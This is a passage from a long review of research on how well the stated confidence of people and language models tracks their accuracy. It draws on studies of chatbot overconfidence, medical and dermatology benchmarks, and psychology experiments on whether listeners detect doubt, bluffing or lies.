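People overestimated their accuracy by 4 points, while the models overestimated theirs by roughly 20 to 60. The models' average confidence was only weakly related to their ability. For example, GPT-3.5 did worse than a coin toss but was as confident as GPT-4o. People used much more of the confidence scale than the models did, and rated nearly 35% of their answers as 50:50.

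When people were completely sure, they were right only 81% of the time. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 were about as overconfident when they stated 100% confidence, but they differed from people at lower levels. People's accuracy fell more slowly than their confidence, so their overconfidence shrank as they became less sure, and at 50% confidence they were right 54% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy fell much faster. By the fitted line, it was right only about 54% of the time when it stated 90% confidence. In every model except Llama 3.2, overconfidence grew as confidence fell.

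Sun and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know little about a subject also fail to see how little they know. Someone who recognises a Roman emperor's name may realise that they know hardly any Roman history, but the researchers argue that a model cannot detect what its training text left out. The experiment did not test this mechanism, and a simpler explanation also fits. Most of GPT-4o's ratings were within a few points of 94%, so a small drop in rating had to represent a large difference in accuracy.

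### What people did with the models' answers

In a second experiment, participants answered a question, rated their confidence and could then revise both. Before revising, one group saw an answer from o1, GPT-4o or Llama 3.1. Another group saw the answer and the model's stated confidence, and a control group saw neither.

Seeing a model's answer raised people's accuracy by 5.6 to 7 points, but it raised their confidence by more. Participants were already overconfident by about 4 points before they saw the answer. Their overconfidence grew by 4.2 points in the group that saw only the answer and by 7.6 points in the group that also saw the model's confidence. The second group was not significantly more accurate than the first.

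People who had been fairly sure of their first answer hardly changed. Among those who had been less sure than average, seeing the model's answer alone raised accuracy by 8.6 points and overconfidence by 7.0, while seeing the answer with its rating raised them by 11.9 and 14.1. Their accuracy improved partly because people and models were unsure about different questions. The correlation between people's average confidence in a question and the models' was only 0.08, so someone who was unsure usually got a model answer that was about as good as usual.

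The models were often wrong when they gave a confidence rating between 80% and 90%, so a rating in that range should have made participants cautious. Answers with such ratings did not improve people's accuracy, yet overconfidence rose by about 13 points among those who saw the answer alone and by 16 among those who also saw the rating. The second group probably took "85%" at face value. Unlike listeners who get to know the imaginary adviser C, they answered too few questions to learn that answers with such ratings were often wrong.

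### Estimated scores and actual scores

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, ran five studies with Americans recruited through Prolific and with chatbots that were free to the public at the time. In the first two, participants predicted the winners of American football games and Academy Awards. In the third, they identified objects in rough sketches that amateurs had drawn in 20 seconds. In the fourth, they answered general trivia questions that were hard to look up. In the fifth, they answered questions about an unnamed university, based on data that had never been online.

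Participants rated the chance that each answer was right. In the last three studies they also estimated their total score after a practice round and again after the main round. People earned small bonuses for correct answers and accurate estimates. The researchers gave each chatbot the same tasks many times, up to 100 in the later studies.

Overconfidence was not universal in the prediction tasks. People called 60.6% of the football games correctly and had expected 58.7%. Gemini 1.0 Ultra picked an average of 6.13 of the nine Academy Award winners and had expected exactly that. The other three studies produced larger errors:

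| Task | Participant | Actual score | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 sketches | People | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| 22 trivia questions | People | 11.5 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 13.8 | 17.1 | 17.2 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9.8 | 14.8 | 16.5 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 16.2 | 14.1 | 15.1 |
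| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 13.2 | 14.8 | 13.7 |
| 30 questions on one university | People | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini recognised fewer than one of the 20 sketches on average, but afterwards estimated that it had recognised more than 14. Before starting, it had predicted about 10, so its estimate became less accurate after it did the task.

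In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, an article published by the researchers' employer, Carnegie Mellon University, Bittel reports that only the humans seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. The scores support this for ChatGPT and Gemini, which raised their estimates every time, but not for Claude Haiku, which lowered its estimate in both quizzes and came closer to its real score each time.

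People lowered their estimates in all three studies, but this did not always make the estimates more accurate. On the sketches, the average gap between a person's estimate and their score shrank from 2.95 to 2.36. In the trivia quiz, people's first estimate had been about right, but they then lowered it to 9.7 out of 22, below the 11 they could expect from tossing a coin. Some of what looks like learning from experience may therefore be a general loss of confidence after a hard task.

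Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on how the task felt, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that models have no such experience. Haiku's corrections show that a model can sometimes revise sensibly without it, perhaps by using other signs of difficulty in the questions or its own answers.

### Whether confidence separated right answers from wrong ones

An estimate of the total score doesn't show which answers are wrong, so confidence ratings for individual answers are more useful as cues to error. Cash and colleagues calculated the AUC of these ratings for people in two ways. The pooled figure combines everyone's answers, so it is lower when one person's 70% means the same as another's 90%. The individual figure averages each participant's AUC, and it is the fairer comparison with a model because all of a model's runs come from the same system.

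| Task | People, pooled | People, individually | Models, by run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.52 | 0.62 | ChatGPT 0.61, Bard 0.62 |
| Academy Awards | 0.58 | 0.68 | ChatGPT 0.79, Gemini 0.63 |
| Sketches | 0.79 | 0.83 | ChatGPT 0.77, Gemini 0.83 |
| General trivia | 0.50 | 0.55 | ChatGPT 0.60, Gemini 0.62, Sonnet 0.66, Haiku 0.57 |

Neither people nor models have a consistent advantage. People's confidence predicted their accuracy better than ChatGPT's did on the sketches, but three of the four models did better than people on general trivia. In the quiz about one university, the pooled AUCs were between 0.52 and 0.58 for people and models alike, so confidence did little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The figures for individual participants are noisy because each person answered few questions.

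Gemini's 0.83 on the sketches excludes the 11 of 30 runs in which it got nothing right. Even so, Gemini, which greatly overestimated its score, was somewhat more confident in its few right answers than in its wrong ones.

In Sun and colleagues' results, the correlation between stated confidence and correctness was about 0.26 for GPT-4o and o1. For people, we can calculate an upper limit. Their confidence ratings averaged 70% and stayed between 50% and 100%, so the standard deviation could not exceed 24.5 points. Since their accuracy fell 5 points for every 10-point drop in confidence, the correlation was at most about 0.26. People were much better calibrated than these models, but their confidence was probably no more useful for identifying wrong answers.

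If a rating of 50:50 counts as the warning sign, people gave it on about 47% of their wrong answers to these questions (*s*) and about 29% of their right ones (*f*). Answers with the sign were wrong 46% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without it. The sign was a real but modest cue, and more than half of people's errors came without it.

These results contradict the strong form of Schneier and Sanders's claim that a model is "just as confident" when it is wrong, at least when the model is asked to rate its confidence. Most of the models gave higher confidence ratings to their right answers than to their wrong ones. The clearest exception was Claude Haiku on general trivia, with a pooled AUC of 0.48, but people scored only 0.50 on the same questions.

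A weaker form of the claim still holds, because a difference can be real but too small to be useful. *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure Examination* gives the counts for four models on 237 questions. GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more on 165 of its 166 right answers and 67 of its 71 wrong ones. If a rating below 8 is treated as the sign of an error, it appeared on 5.6% of the wrong answers (*s*) and 0.6% of the right ones (*f*), so it was about nine times as common among the errors. Four of the five answers with a lower rating were wrong, but anyone who checked only those five would have missed the other 67 errors.

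Daniel Oppenheimer, a psychologist who worked on the five studies, told Bittel that a furrowed brow or a slow answer can reveal a person's doubt, and that AI gives fewer such cues. The studies could not test this because both people and chatbots reported their confidence as numbers.

### Easy and hard questions, and newer models

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It may arise because confidence follows accuracy only loosely. When questions get harder, accuracy drops more than confidence does.

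*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Across six sets of questions, the models were 88% confident on average and right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, but most were underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. The researchers did not test people, so the comparison with people relies on older experiments.

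The LifeEval test varies the difficulty of its questions while keeping their type the same. Each question gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the age at which the person will die and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US government life tables give the real probability. For guesses that had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the real probability was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and the real probability was 92.0%.

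These averages combine two types of model with very different results. The five that Michael and colleagues classed as reasoning models, including o3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average confidence of 53.5%, compared with a real probability of 54.2%. The correlation between their confidence and the real probability was 0.94. For the other six models it was 0.48, and their confidence was about 14 points too high. A typical reasoning model of 2025 could therefore lower its confidence in proportion to a question's difficulty, at least when that difficulty was clear from the question itself. Trivia questions give fewer clues about how hard they are.

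The researchers had no rule for scoring answers like "maybe" or "I'm not sure", so they left out the 54 cases in which a model gave one. This probably removed some useful warnings from the analysis.

*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) found that the confidence of three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3, changed less with difficulty than people's did, although the human data came from a 2008 experiment with different questions. On expert-level chemistry, GPT-4o was right 35% of the time, and its confidence was off by about 48 points. When the researchers instead showed it ten questions at a time and asked only how many it could answer, the gap fell to about 16 points. Telling a model to play an expert raised its stated confidence and telling it to play a layman lowered it, while its accuracy stayed about the same, so it was evidently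 choosing the number partly to fit the role.

Newer models are still severely overconfident when asked for a range instead of a percentage. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the share of Germans who score extremely high on conscientiousness. For each estimate, the model had to give an interval it was 95% sure contained the true value. The intervals contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 43% and GPT-5.2 at about 20%. Giving models more time to reason did not consistently improve the results.

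The overconfidence was consistent enough to correct. Hobor and colleagues used 30% of each model's answers to calculate how much to widen its intervals. In most cases, the widened intervals for the remaining answers contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Nobody gave the same 400 questions to people, so it is unclear whether demographers or health statisticians would have done better.

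Part of the problem comes from the later training that turns models into chatbots. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open-weight models before and after this training. It raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but widened the typical gap between confidence and accuracy by 13 points. They also showed each chatbot the same answer as its own reply and as a suggestion from the user. On average, the chatbots were 16 to 27 points more confident when the answer was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. Who gave an answer doesn't affect whether it is right, so this extra confidence is no guide to accuracy. A user can remove some of it by pasting an answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct.

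### Medical questions in 2026

Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, put 500 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical entrance exams to five models. GPT-5 was right 83% of the time and its confidence averaged 81%, so it was slightly underconfident. GPT-4o was right 78% of the time and 91% confident. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, was right half the time and 99% confident.

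The researchers counted the wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence. Their figures put these at about 83% of GPT-4o's errors and 20% of GPT-5's. If lower confidence is the warning sign, *s* was about 17% for GPT-4o and 80% for GPT-5. We can't tell how much of an improvement this is, because the published figures do not give *f*. GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, so it probably gave many of its right answers low ratings too.

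In one experiment, Tahermazandarani and colleagues added warnings to the questions, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. The models' confidence and accuracy hardly changed. The researchers treat the steady confidence as a failure to recognise uncertainty, but the warnings did not change the clinical facts. GPT-5 was already well calibrated, so it was right to keep its confidence steady when its accuracy hardly changed.

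In a second, more worrying experiment, the researchers replaced the right answer to each question with the option "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-5 chose this option only 19% of the time, and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5's average confidence did fall to 69%, so its ratings gave some warning even when it failed to abstain. The option's wording may have made the models less likely to choose it, since a question can contain all the information a doctor needs but not list the right answer. "None of the above" would have been a fairer test. No doctors answered either version of the questions.

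GPT-5 is also more than a year old. On Artificial Analysis's benchmark, the most cautious models of autumn 2026 usually declined to answer when they would otherwise have been wrong. But its questions had right answers that the model might not know, so the two tests measure different kinds of restraint.

In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) looked for the point where a model's confidence breaks down. Nazzal wrote 45 descriptions of fictional patients with memory problems caused by either probable Alzheimer's disease or depression. Some descriptions gave strong evidence for one diagnosis, some gave weak evidence, and others left out information or mixed in signs of the other illness. Nazzal gave each description to GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, with three versions of the instructions.

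When a case had a correct diagnosis, the model was right 93.5% of the time with an average confidence of 78.4%, so it was underconfident. Its AUC was 0.88, well above most of the figures for people or models in the other studies. But when moderate signs of Alzheimer's appeared alongside signs of depression, it was right in only four of nine trials and still 72.8% confident. Missing information lowered its confidence by about 5 points, but conflicting information did not lower it significantly.

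Nine trials are very few, and they came from only three fictional patients. The model made about seven errors in the whole experiment, so the AUC is also uncertain. The failure is still plausible, because overall confidence was also a poor guide to errors among the internists whom Meyer and colleagues tested alone. Their confidence hardly fell on the cases that nearly all of them got wrong.

Larger models did not always have more informative confidence. Nazzal found an AUC of 0.92 for GPT-5, 0.79 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.64 for GPT-5 nano. GPT-5.5 diagnosed every patient correctly with an average confidence of 78.6%, so it was underconfident by 21 points. Because it made no errors, it had no AUC, and the experiment cannot show whether it would be less confident in its mistakes on harder cases.

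### Specialists on the same items

Sun and colleagues and Cash and colleagues tested people on questions outside their expertise. Han and Dunning found that experts were at least as confident in their wrong answers as non-experts were in theirs, so lay people's good calibration on obscure trivia may not extend to professionals at work.

*GRACE* (2025) comes somewhat closer to testing skilled people. Expert writers composed quiz questions of at least five sentences, with each clue easier than the last, and teams of people and models competed live to answer them. A team could interrupt as soon as it thought it knew the answer, so buzzing early showed confidence without anyone having to state a percentage. Researchers can also use the design to find individual questions on which models were much worse than people at holding back a wrong answer. But quiz players have practised this judgement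 and get immediate feedback on it, unlike many doctors.

The best comparison with specialists concerns skin complaints. In *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, Dolphin and Knowles (2026) used photographs taken by patients. Three US dermatologists had already examined the photographs, each listing up to three diagnoses and rating their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Dolphin and Knowles asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, all cheaper than their makers' best models, for the same kind of list from the same photographs.

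With no biopsies to settle who was right, researchers measured agreement. For 78 cases, they compared each dermatologist, and then each model, with the other two dermatologists. A dermatologist's first choice matched the pair's leading diagnosis 28.6% of the time, and Gemini's matched it 29.1% of the time. A dermatologist's list shared at least one diagnosis with a colleague's 74.4% of the time, compared with 68.4% for Gemini's list. The cases were harder than average, and some of the disagreement was trivial, such as naming the same fungal infection after a different part of the body.

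The models' confidence in their first choice was almost constant, averaging 4.1 to 4.2 out of 5 over 318 cases. Its correlation with the dermatologists' confidence in the case was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude. A clinic that referred patients to a dermatologist only when the model was unsure would therefore have missed many of the cases the dermatologists found difficult.

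The models' ratings did rise with dermatologists' agreement when Dolphin and Knowles included second and third choices. Diagnoses that Gemini rated 5 appeared on at least one dermatologist's list 67% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini, and diagnoses with lower ratings appeared less often. But a model naturally rates its third guess lower than its first, and third guesses are usually wrong, so much of the rise may come from this ranking. The ranking is little help to a patient who hears only the first diagnosis.

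The flat confidence also doesn't prove that the models' errors came without warning. The correlations compare a model's confidence with how hard dermatologists found the case, not with whether the model was wrong, and a model's high confidence might be justified even on a case the panel found hard. To apply the test of *s* and *f*, we would need the share of low confidence ratings among the first choices that colleagues rejected and among those they shared.

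The study does not report the same calculation for the dermatologists, so it does not show whether a dermatologist's low rating predicted disagreement with colleagues. The dermatologists were less confident than the models overall, averaging 2.65 out of 5 across all their diagnoses compared with 3.0 to 3.2. The public data do not label which dermatologist gave which diagnosis, so Dolphin and Knowles had to reconstruct this from the order of the ratings, and succeeded for only the 78 cases. Those cases would be enough for a first attempt at comparing specialists' and models' low confidence ratings on the same patients.

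## Experiments on whether listeners notice a mistaken or bluffing person

Unless a patient asks how sure the doctor is, the patient has to pick up any doubt from cues such as a pause, an "um" or a frown. Oppenheimer's remark that AI gives fewer such cues rests on two assumptions, that people give them when they are wrong and that listeners notice. Psychologists have tested both, though mostly with trivia questions and volunteers.

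### Doubt in the voice and face

In *On the course of answering questions* (1993), Vicki Smith and Herbert Clark asked people 40 factual questions in conversation. Participants then rated how likely they were to recognise each correct answer, which psychologists call the feeling of knowing, and took a multiple-choice test. The weaker the feeling, the more slowly people answered, and the more often they said "uh" or "um", ended on a rising tone or added a phrase such as "I guess". But people who said "I don't know" replied fastest when the feeling was weakest, so a long pause before "I don't know" suggested that the person might know the answer.

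Swerts, Krahmer and colleagues (2003), in *Audiovisual cues to uncertainty*, repeated the experiment with 20 staff and students at a Dutch university and filmed their faces. Participants gave 704 answers, declined to answer 96 times and rated their feeling of knowing from 1 to 7. The table covers only the 704 answers and five of the nine signs the researchers recorded. Its last column is estimated from the averages.

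| Sign | Feeling of knowing with the sign | Without it | Approximate share of answers with the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd facial expression | 5.17 | 6.37 | 4% |
| Delay | 5.24 | 6.54 | 17% |
| Eyebrow movement | 5.74 | 6.46 | 19% |
| "Uh" or "um" | 5.79 | 6.50 | 25% |
| High tone at the end | 6.08 | 6.43 | 31% |

All nine signs were associated with a weaker feeling of knowing, so people do show doubt. But the two signs with the largest differences, delays and odd facial expressions, each accompanied fewer than one in five answers. The odd expressions that Oppenheimer's furrowed brow brings to mind were rare.

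The signs also track how sure people feel, which is not the same as whether they are right. Participants' feeling of knowing averaged 6.55 for right answers, 5.29 for wrong ones and 3.03 when they declined to answer. They evidently felt fairly sure of many wrong answers, so they had little doubt to show. The published averages don't give *s* and *f* for any of the signs. For example, about 17% of the answers came after a delay and 18% were wrong, but the delayed answers could have been mostly wrong or mostly right.

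The participants had little reason to hide their doubts. Smith and Clark suggested that speakers hedge partly to save face, because a wrong answer looks less foolish if the speaker admitted doubt. A consultant whose client is paying for certainty may save face by hiding doubt instead. Krahmer and Swerts (2005), in *How children and adults produce and perceive uncertainty in audiovisual speech*, found that children aged seven and eight showed smaller differences between sure and unsure answers than adults did. This may mean that people partly learn to display doubt as they grow up. If so, they could presumably also learn to conceal it.

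### What listeners pick up

In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing*, Brennan and Williams (1995) played recorded answers to listeners, who judged whether the speaker knew the answer. Listeners gave lower ratings to answers that followed a long pause or ended on a rising tone. To test whether the pause itself was responsible, they edited recordings so that an answer came after either one second or five. Speakers seemed more knowledgeable after the one-second pause. An "um" or "uh" lowered the ratings more than a silent pause did, and the two had the same effect.

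To measure how large the effect could be, Swerts and colleagues chose 60 responses, half of them answers and half refusals, and had 120 students rate the speaker's certainty from 1 to 7. One group saw and heard the clips, another only heard them, and a third watched them without sound.

| What the students had | Average rating when the speaker felt sure | When the speaker felt unsure | Difference |
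|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and picture | 5.05 | 2.37 | 2.69 |
| Sound only | 4.89 | 2.67 | 2.22 |
| Picture only | 4.43 | 2.90 | 1.53 |

These are big differences on a seven-point scale, but Swerts and colleagues used only responses from the top and bottom of each speaker's ratings. Most answers in a real conversation would be harder to judge.

Observers also know less about a speaker's knowledge than the speaker does. In *The Feeling of Another Person's Knowing* (Jameson, Nelson and colleagues, 1993), 106 people tried to answer general-knowledge questions and predicted whether they would later recognise the answers to those they had missed. People who had observed them predicted this better than people who had not, but less well than the participants themselves.

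For a listener to notice an error in this way, the speaker must feel unsure of the wrong answer, show it and be understood. Each step weakens the warning. In the answers Swerts and colleagues filmed, the number of signs of uncertainty had a correlation of −0.42 with the feeling of knowing. If being wrong had a correlation of 0.4 with feeling unsure, and affected the signs only through that feeling, the correlation between the signs and error would be about 0.4 × 0.42, or 0.17, before any listener misread them.

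Wixted and Wells (2017) reviewed research on eyewitnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. They concluded that when police run the line-up properly, witnesses who are highly confident in their first identification are surprisingly accurate, while those with low confidence are often wrong. A witness's confidence can therefore be a good cue for jurors, provided that the witness expressed it at the first identification and nobody had influenced it.

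### The Dr. Fox lecture

The best-known evidence that listeners miss a bluff comes from a lecture in the early 1970s. Donald Naftulin, John Ware and Frank Donnelly hired an actor, introduced him as Dr. Myron L. Fox, an authority on applying mathematics to human behaviour, and had him speak on "Mathematical Game Theory as Applied to Physician Education", a subject he knew nothing about. According to the statistics magazine Significance, the talk mixed phrases borrowed from a Scientific American article on game theory with references to unrelated subjects.

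The talk lasted an hour, followed by a half-hour discussion that was as contrived as the lecture, according to Knight (1977) in *The Dr. Fox Effect*. *Unintelligible Management Research and Academic Prestige* (Armstrong, 1980) reports that 55 people heard the talk over three occasions, including psychiatrists, psychologists, social workers and educators, and that none of them realised it was nonsense. At the session described in Significance, everyone said that Dr. Fox had stimulated their thinking, and 90% said that he had organised his material well. According to Kurtz (2014) in *Reevaluating 'Dr. Fox Effect,' Study Finds Students Can Spot a Nonsensical Lesson*, some people even said they had read the publications of Dr. Fox, who did not exist.

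The experiment is weaker than its fame suggests. It had no control group, so it can't show how the same audiences would have rated a sound lecture on game theory. If they would have rated that lecture lower, their ratings did distinguish between the two, but favored the wrong one. The questionnaire asked for yes-or-no answers, which encourages people to agree. Most of the audience probably knew little game theory, so they could not check the content and had to rely on the delivery and the speaker's credentials.

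Eyal Peer and Elisha Babad dealt with several of these problems in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited* (2014). They showed the original film to students, with control groups this time. In different versions, they dropped the claim that Dr. Fox was a world expert, reversed the wording of the questions, warned students about the tendency to agree, and tried the film on graduate students who had studied game theory. Students liked the lecture in every version, but when asked whether they had learned anything from it, almost all said no.

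Peer and Babad concluded that the students had enjoyed the talk without being taken in. This rules out the idea that a charming speaker can make students believe they have learned something from an empty lecture. But it doesn't show that the students recognised a fraud, because people also learn nothing from a sound lecture that is too advanced for them. They may still trust a speaker they couldn't follow, just as a patient who didn't understand the doctor may still take the medicine.

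Later experiments used real lectures and varied how much they contained. Knight describes one by Williams and Ware in which a lecturer delivered three levels of content in either a flat or an expressive manner. Students who heard the flat delivery were less satisfied when the lecture contained little, but the ratings from those who heard the expressive delivery didn't reflect the content. In a similar experiment with 207 students, reported by Discover, those who saw the expressive lectures also scored higher on a 26-question test. Good delivery therefore helps people learn and doesn't imply that a talk is empty, but it seems to remove a cue that listeners would otherwise use to notice when a talk contains little.

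Scholars have repeated the original finding with little checking. Kurtz reports that Mikhail Simkin, who studies citations, wrote to 70 authors who had cited the 1973 article. Of the 48 who replied, five had watched the film. Babad had also cited the article without watching the film, and he changed his mind about the research after seeing it.

### Confident advisers, skilled bluffers and liars

Dr. Fox had a false title as well as a confident manner, but Paul Price and Eric Stone isolated the effect of confidence in three experiments, reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004). College students compared two fictional financial advisers who had each estimated the chance that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, while the other gave more extreme estimates and was overconfident. Students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser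 in all three experiments, and confidence affected how much they thought the advisers knew in the two that examined this. In Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), Stone says that people credit the more confident adviser with more correct judgements even when that adviser did not make more.

The preference makes some sense, because someone who knows more about stocks can justifiably give more extreme estimates. Without other evidence, an extreme estimate is therefore a reasonable sign of knowledge. If two advisers rank the stocks in the same order, a client who only wants to know which to buy can use either, just as imaginary advisers B and C are equally useful for finding errors. The overconfident adviser does harm when the client takes "95%" literally in deciding how much money to risk.

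Not everyone has this preference. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people who think more reflectively see moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, unless the situation seems to allow certainty. When advisers make several predictions, people also treat variation in their confidence as a sign of expertise, so an adviser whose confidence is lower on average but varies more can seem more expert. This is sensible, as the example of imaginary adviser A illustrates.

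A language researcher writes in Bangor University's *Five ways to tell if someone is an expert, or just confident* (2022) that it takes little knowledge to sound certain. The researcher adds that experts may know exactly what they cannot be sure about, while other people may confidently talk nonsense, sometimes without believing it. Martin Turpin and colleagues studied people who do this well in *Bullshit Ability as an Honest Signal of Intelligence* (2021), asking participants to write convincing explanations of concepts without worrying about whether the explanations were true. The people whose explanations readers found most satisfying tended to score higher on intelligence tests, and readers also judged them more intelligent.

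On average, these readers were right about how clever the writers were. They would be wrong to infer that a clever writer's explanation was correct. Clever specialists are presumably better than most people at inventing a plausible answer, and a client who correctly judges that a lawyer is bright has learned little about whether the lawyer has read the case.

The closest large body of evidence on whether listeners notice bluffing concerns lies, since bluffers, like liars, know they are pretending. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006) combined experiments in which more than 24,000 judges, without special aids, heard or watched people lying or telling the truth. The judges were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 47% of the lies and 39% of the true statements to be lies. If the warning sign is that a person seems to be lying,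 those figures are *s* and *f*, and the AUC is 0.54. This is slightly worse than the 0.56 for the verbal certainty of the models that Sadi and colleagues tested, though the tasks have little in common.

Lying in a laboratory differs somewhat from bluffing at work. Most volunteers risk nothing if the judge catches them. Liars also know the truth and must avoid saying it, while bluffers only have to hide that they don't know. Real stakes might make bluffers more nervous, but specialists have had years of practice at sounding sure. Sincere mistakes should be even harder to detect by these means, because the speaker has nothing to conceal.

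### When a confident mistake comes to light

Listeners do much better once they learn that a speaker has been wrong. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues describe two experiments in which college students judged witnesses. In the second, according to The Psychologist, a confident witness and an unconfident one gave conflicting accounts of a car accident. Students at first found the confident witness more credible, but reversed their judgment after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

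Both witnesses had made the same mistake about a side issue, so the students were not just counting errors. They seem to have considered whether a witness's confidence was a reliable sign of accuracy. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reached the same conclusion in two further experiments with opposing witnesses to an accident. Credibility depended on whether the witness had been justified in being sure, not on confidence or accuracy alone. People rely on confidence when they have no other information, and stop relying on it when they learn how a particular person's confidence relates to the facts.

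A confident mistake should greatly reduce a listener's trust in an adviser because bluffers make such mistakes more often than careful people do. Suppose a listener thinks half of all confident advisers are careful people who are right 95% of the time when they sound sure, and the other half are bluffers who are right 60% of the time. One confident mistake raises the chance that an adviser is a bluffer from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or 89%. The expected accuracy of that adviser's next confident answer falls from 78% to 64%. A mistake by someone who said "I'm only guessing" should change the listener's opinion much less, because careful people are often wrong when they guess.

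This remedy works only if the listener finds out about the mistake and can connect it with whoever speaks next. The experimenters told the students about the error, but in ordinary life someone has to discover it. Suppose a doctor is wrong in one confident answer out of 20, and patients find out about one mistake in ten. Patients then learn of one mistake per 200 confident answers, so someone who gets five confident answers a year from the doctor would wait 40 years, on average, to learn of one. Until then, the patient can judge only by the doctor's manner. Hospitals, professional bodies and colleagues can shorten the wait by pooling what many patients learn, if they keep records under the doctor's name.

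The second condition is weaker for unsigned leaflets and reports by large teams. A reader who finds an error in a consulting firm's report may not know which team member made it or whether that person wrote the next report. The reader can still distrust the firm, which is fair if it checks all its reports the same way. A chatbot also has a name, but its maker can replace the model behind it, so a mistake by last year's model may be weak evidence about this year's.

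The remedy can also be unfair, because a witness who is wrong about the morning may still be right about the accident, and the students could not know how closely the two were connected. *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* tested students reading about invented witnesses, so it is uncertain how much jurors who spend days listening to a real witness would change their minds. Still, witnesses who make confident errors risk losing credibility, and Kalai and colleagues want tests of language models to penalise such errors in a similar way.

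### Speech and writing

A written answer has no pauses, rising tones or eyebrow movements. Bower, Han and colleagues (2024), in *How experts and novices judge other people's knowledgeability from language use*, tested how well readers can judge a writer's knowledge without these cues. They had 100 people write short descriptions, typically about seven words long, of pictures on subjects such as basketball or famous authors, and answer 30 multiple-choice questions on each subject. Another 160 people then read two writers' descriptions of the same pictures and guessed which writer had scored higher on the questions.

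Readers guessed correctly 65% of the time after one picture and 74% after twelve. The 74% was close to the best they could have done, because the quiz scores were imprecise. Someone who knew how two writers had scored on half of the questions could have predicted which of them scored higher on the other half only 79% of the time.

Readers mainly relied on specific details, such as a name or a fact that wasn't visible in the picture, and these were a good guide to the writer's knowledge. Writers who got more than 90% of the questions right gave an average of 1.68 such details per picture, compared with 0.55 for those who got fewer than half right. The number of words was not clearly related to knowledge, and neither was the number of false details, until the researchers compared descriptions of the same pictures.

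The results are less reassuring for false details, such as one writer's claim that Stephen King wrote *Jurassic Park*. In Bower and colleagues' model of the readers' choices, each extra true detail multiplied the odds of choosing a writer by about 1.38. A false detail still multiplied the odds by about 1.15 for readers who knew little about the subject and got only half of the quiz questions right, but it made almost no difference for readers who got 90% right.

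Two features of the experiment limit its relevance to bluffing. Writers who lacked specific knowledge were told to describe the picture in general terms, and nobody gained by seeming knowledgeable. Only 14% of the specific details were false. A bluffer would supply names and dates anyway, and readers who judge by detail would then choose the bluffer. The Association for Psychological Science cites the study as a reason to expect that non-experts will miss language models' errors.

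Readers also judged which of two writers was better informed. That judgment is useful, but a reader can get it right without knowing which of the better-informed writer's sentences are wrong.

Style can influence readers even when the content stays the same. Armstrong rewrote the concluding sections of four management papers in simpler prose and asked 32 professors to rate the competence of the research from 1 to 7, without naming the journals or authors. The simplified versions averaged 3.3 and the published ones 4.1. Armstrong also wrote harder-to-read versions for two of the papers, which scored slightly lower than the originals but higher than the simplified versions. Armstrong called the support for the Dr. Fox effect modest because the study used few professors and few passages. The ratings suggest that readers associate competence more with the usual academic style than with obscurity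 itself.

Writers can also remove most of the cues they would have given in conversation. A specialist may hesitate over a sentence in a report, rewrite it and ask a colleague about it, but the client sees only the final version. Hedges such as "probably" can survive, if the writer or an editor doesn't cut them for clarity. In the experiment by Swerts and colleagues, removing only the picture reduced the difference between sure and unsure speakers by about a sixth, and removing only the sound reduced it by more than two-fifths. Writing removes both, but the researchers did not ask anyone to judge a transcript, so their experiment doesn't show how well people can detect uncertainty from the words alone.

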